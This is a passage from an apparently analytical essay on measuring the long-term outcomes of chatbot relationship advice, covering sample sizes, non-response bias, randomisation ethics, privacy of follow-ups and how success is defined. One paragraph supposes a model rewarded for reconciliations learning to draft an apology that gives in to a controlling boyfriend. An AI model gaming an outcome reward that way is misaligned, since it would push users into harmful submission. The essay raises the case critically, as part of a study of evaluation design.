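The largest companies could manage this. Judging by the figures in Anthropic's guidance study, about 0.7% of Claude's conversations involve relationship guidance, so finding 31,000 of them would require about 4.4 million conversations. A small company or a university could not collect that many, but it could pay people to take part, as Luettgau and colleagues did. About 95% of their participants returned for the follow-up, and at that rate 3,300 conversations would be enough.

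Five points may also be optimistic. The three-week study's effect on social satisfaction, 0.20 standard deviations, would correspond to about 8 points on an outcome with a 50% base rate. But those participants had up to 12 conversations, all with the same kind of AI, and a single reply would probably have a smaller effect. Cheng and colleagues found larger effects on willingness to repair a relationship, but they compared endorsement with blame and asked about people's intentions right after the advice.

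Effects on broader outcomes would be even harder to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes to what social media users see typically alter well-being and similar measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 6,300 answers per group. One platform told the workshop that "a narrow scope works", and that is probably true here too. Asking whether the user has heard the partner's side should be more informative than asking about life satisfaction.

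These numbers are for comparing two kinds of reply. Training a reward model to recognise good replies to many different quarrels would take far more data, so a company might do better to use later outcomes to check a model trained on other labels, and perhaps to decide how much weight each kind of label should get.

### People who don't answer

As with thumbs-ups, the people who answer follow-up questions may differ from those who don't. Suppose a company gives reply A to 10,000 users and reply B to another 10,000, and half of each group make up with their partner. Ten percent of users answer the follow-up, but the rate is only 8% among those who received reply A and did not make up, perhaps because they are embarrassed. The company hears from 500 reconciled and 400 unreconciled users of reply A, so reply A appears to have a success rate of nearly 56%, compared with 50% for reply B. This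 false advantage is larger than the real difference the study was meant to detect.

Some users also stop using chatbots, so a later question inside the app would not reach them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Only 37% completed the second survey, and a quarter of those who did no longer used chatbots.

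People who stop using an AI may be the ones its advice helped. In an interview study, *From Content to Strategy* (2026), about half of the participants said that AI had really helped them manage their relationships, and these people tended to use it less over time. Some said they had learned to communicate well on their own. Many of those who saw little effect wanted to keep using it. A company that surveyed only its current users, or treated return visits as a sign of success, could therefore conclude that its most helpful replies had failed.

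The survey of Character.AI users used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to respond and adjusts the results accordingly. The correction is more reliable if researchers know of a factor that affects whether people respond but not how their quarrel turned out. A company could create such a factor by sending extra reminders to a random half of its users.

### Other causes and privacy

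A quarrel can end well or badly for reasons unrelated to the AI's reply. The user's partner may apologise the next morning, or their father may insult them again. Comparing people who followed the advice with people who didn't would not solve this problem. Luettgau and colleagues found that well-being improved more among participants who followed the chatbot's advice than among those who ignored it, even in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies. People who act on suggestions may be more ready to change, or may report improvement because they think the researchers expect it.

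Random assignment deals with this on average, since apologies and insults should be equally common in both groups. But it also means giving some people a reply that the company suspects is worse. It would be hard to justify randomly telling users that their partner is selfish to measure how many break up. A company could more reasonably compare two versions of reply B, or its current model with a new one that it has good reason to think is at least as fair.

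Follow-up questions also require a company to keep a record of a user's quarrel and bring it up again. Some users would find this considerate, but others would find it intrusive, particularly if they had hoped to forget the quarrel. The partner could also see a notification such as "Did things improve with your partner?", which could be dangerous for a user whose partner reads their messages.

The company should therefore ask for permission first, leave all details out of notifications and never follow up when there are signs of abuse. A surrogate index would reduce the intrusion, because only a consenting group would have to report how their quarrels ended. But people who consent might differ from everyone else, which would make the method's third assumption less plausible.

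### What counts as a good outcome

The calculation above counted making up as success, but some couples are better off apart. A break-up may be the best result if the dinner user's partner humiliates them every month. Reconciliation could also be the worst outcome for the woman whose boyfriend demands to see her location. A model rewarded whenever couples stayed together might learn to write her letter of apology, since giving in would probably end the argument sooner than refusing.

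Measuring well-being avoids this problem but leaves out the effect on the absent party. The dinner user might feel much better after telling the whole family that their partner is selfish. A company could instead ask users at the start what they hope for, and later ask whether they achieved it. This respects their autonomy, but a furious user's goal may change from revenge that evening to an apology a week later.

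Asking about regret is better because it lets users judge by their own later standards. Their answers still depend on what they have learned since, and reflect harm to the partner only if users regret causing it.

People may agree more easily on what should happen during a quarrel than on how it should end. In most disputes, good signs are that the user has heard the other person's explanation, hasn't accused them of something they didn't do, and hasn't made a major decision while furious. A couple can do all of this and still separate. Abuse is again an exception, since a victim shouldn't have to hear out the person who hurts them.

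### Users who never find out

Delayed ratings work best when users later discover their mistakes. A shopper who buys the wrong television finds out when they switch it on. The dinner user may never find out about their father's insult, especially if reply A persuades them to end the relationship without asking. A year later, they could still be grateful for the advice.

Suppose that all 90 users whose partners left without explanation receive reply A, and that its verdict is fair in 50 cases and unfair in 40. If only 10 of those 40 users learn about the insult and change their minds, the other 80 of the 90 users may still approve of the reply a month later. That would be an approval rate of 89%, although the verdict was unfair in 44% of cases. Users who received reply B might be less satisfied, because some of them had a difficult conversation and learned that they owed their partner an apology.

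A company could look separately at users who have since heard their partner's side. But reply B encourages users to ask for it, so more of them would hear it than after reply A, and the two groups who had heard it would not be comparable. It would be better to record whether every user heard their partner's side and treat that as an outcome. The company could also collect the two-sided labels described earlier from a few consenting couples a month later, which would catch some of the unfair verdicts that users still believe.
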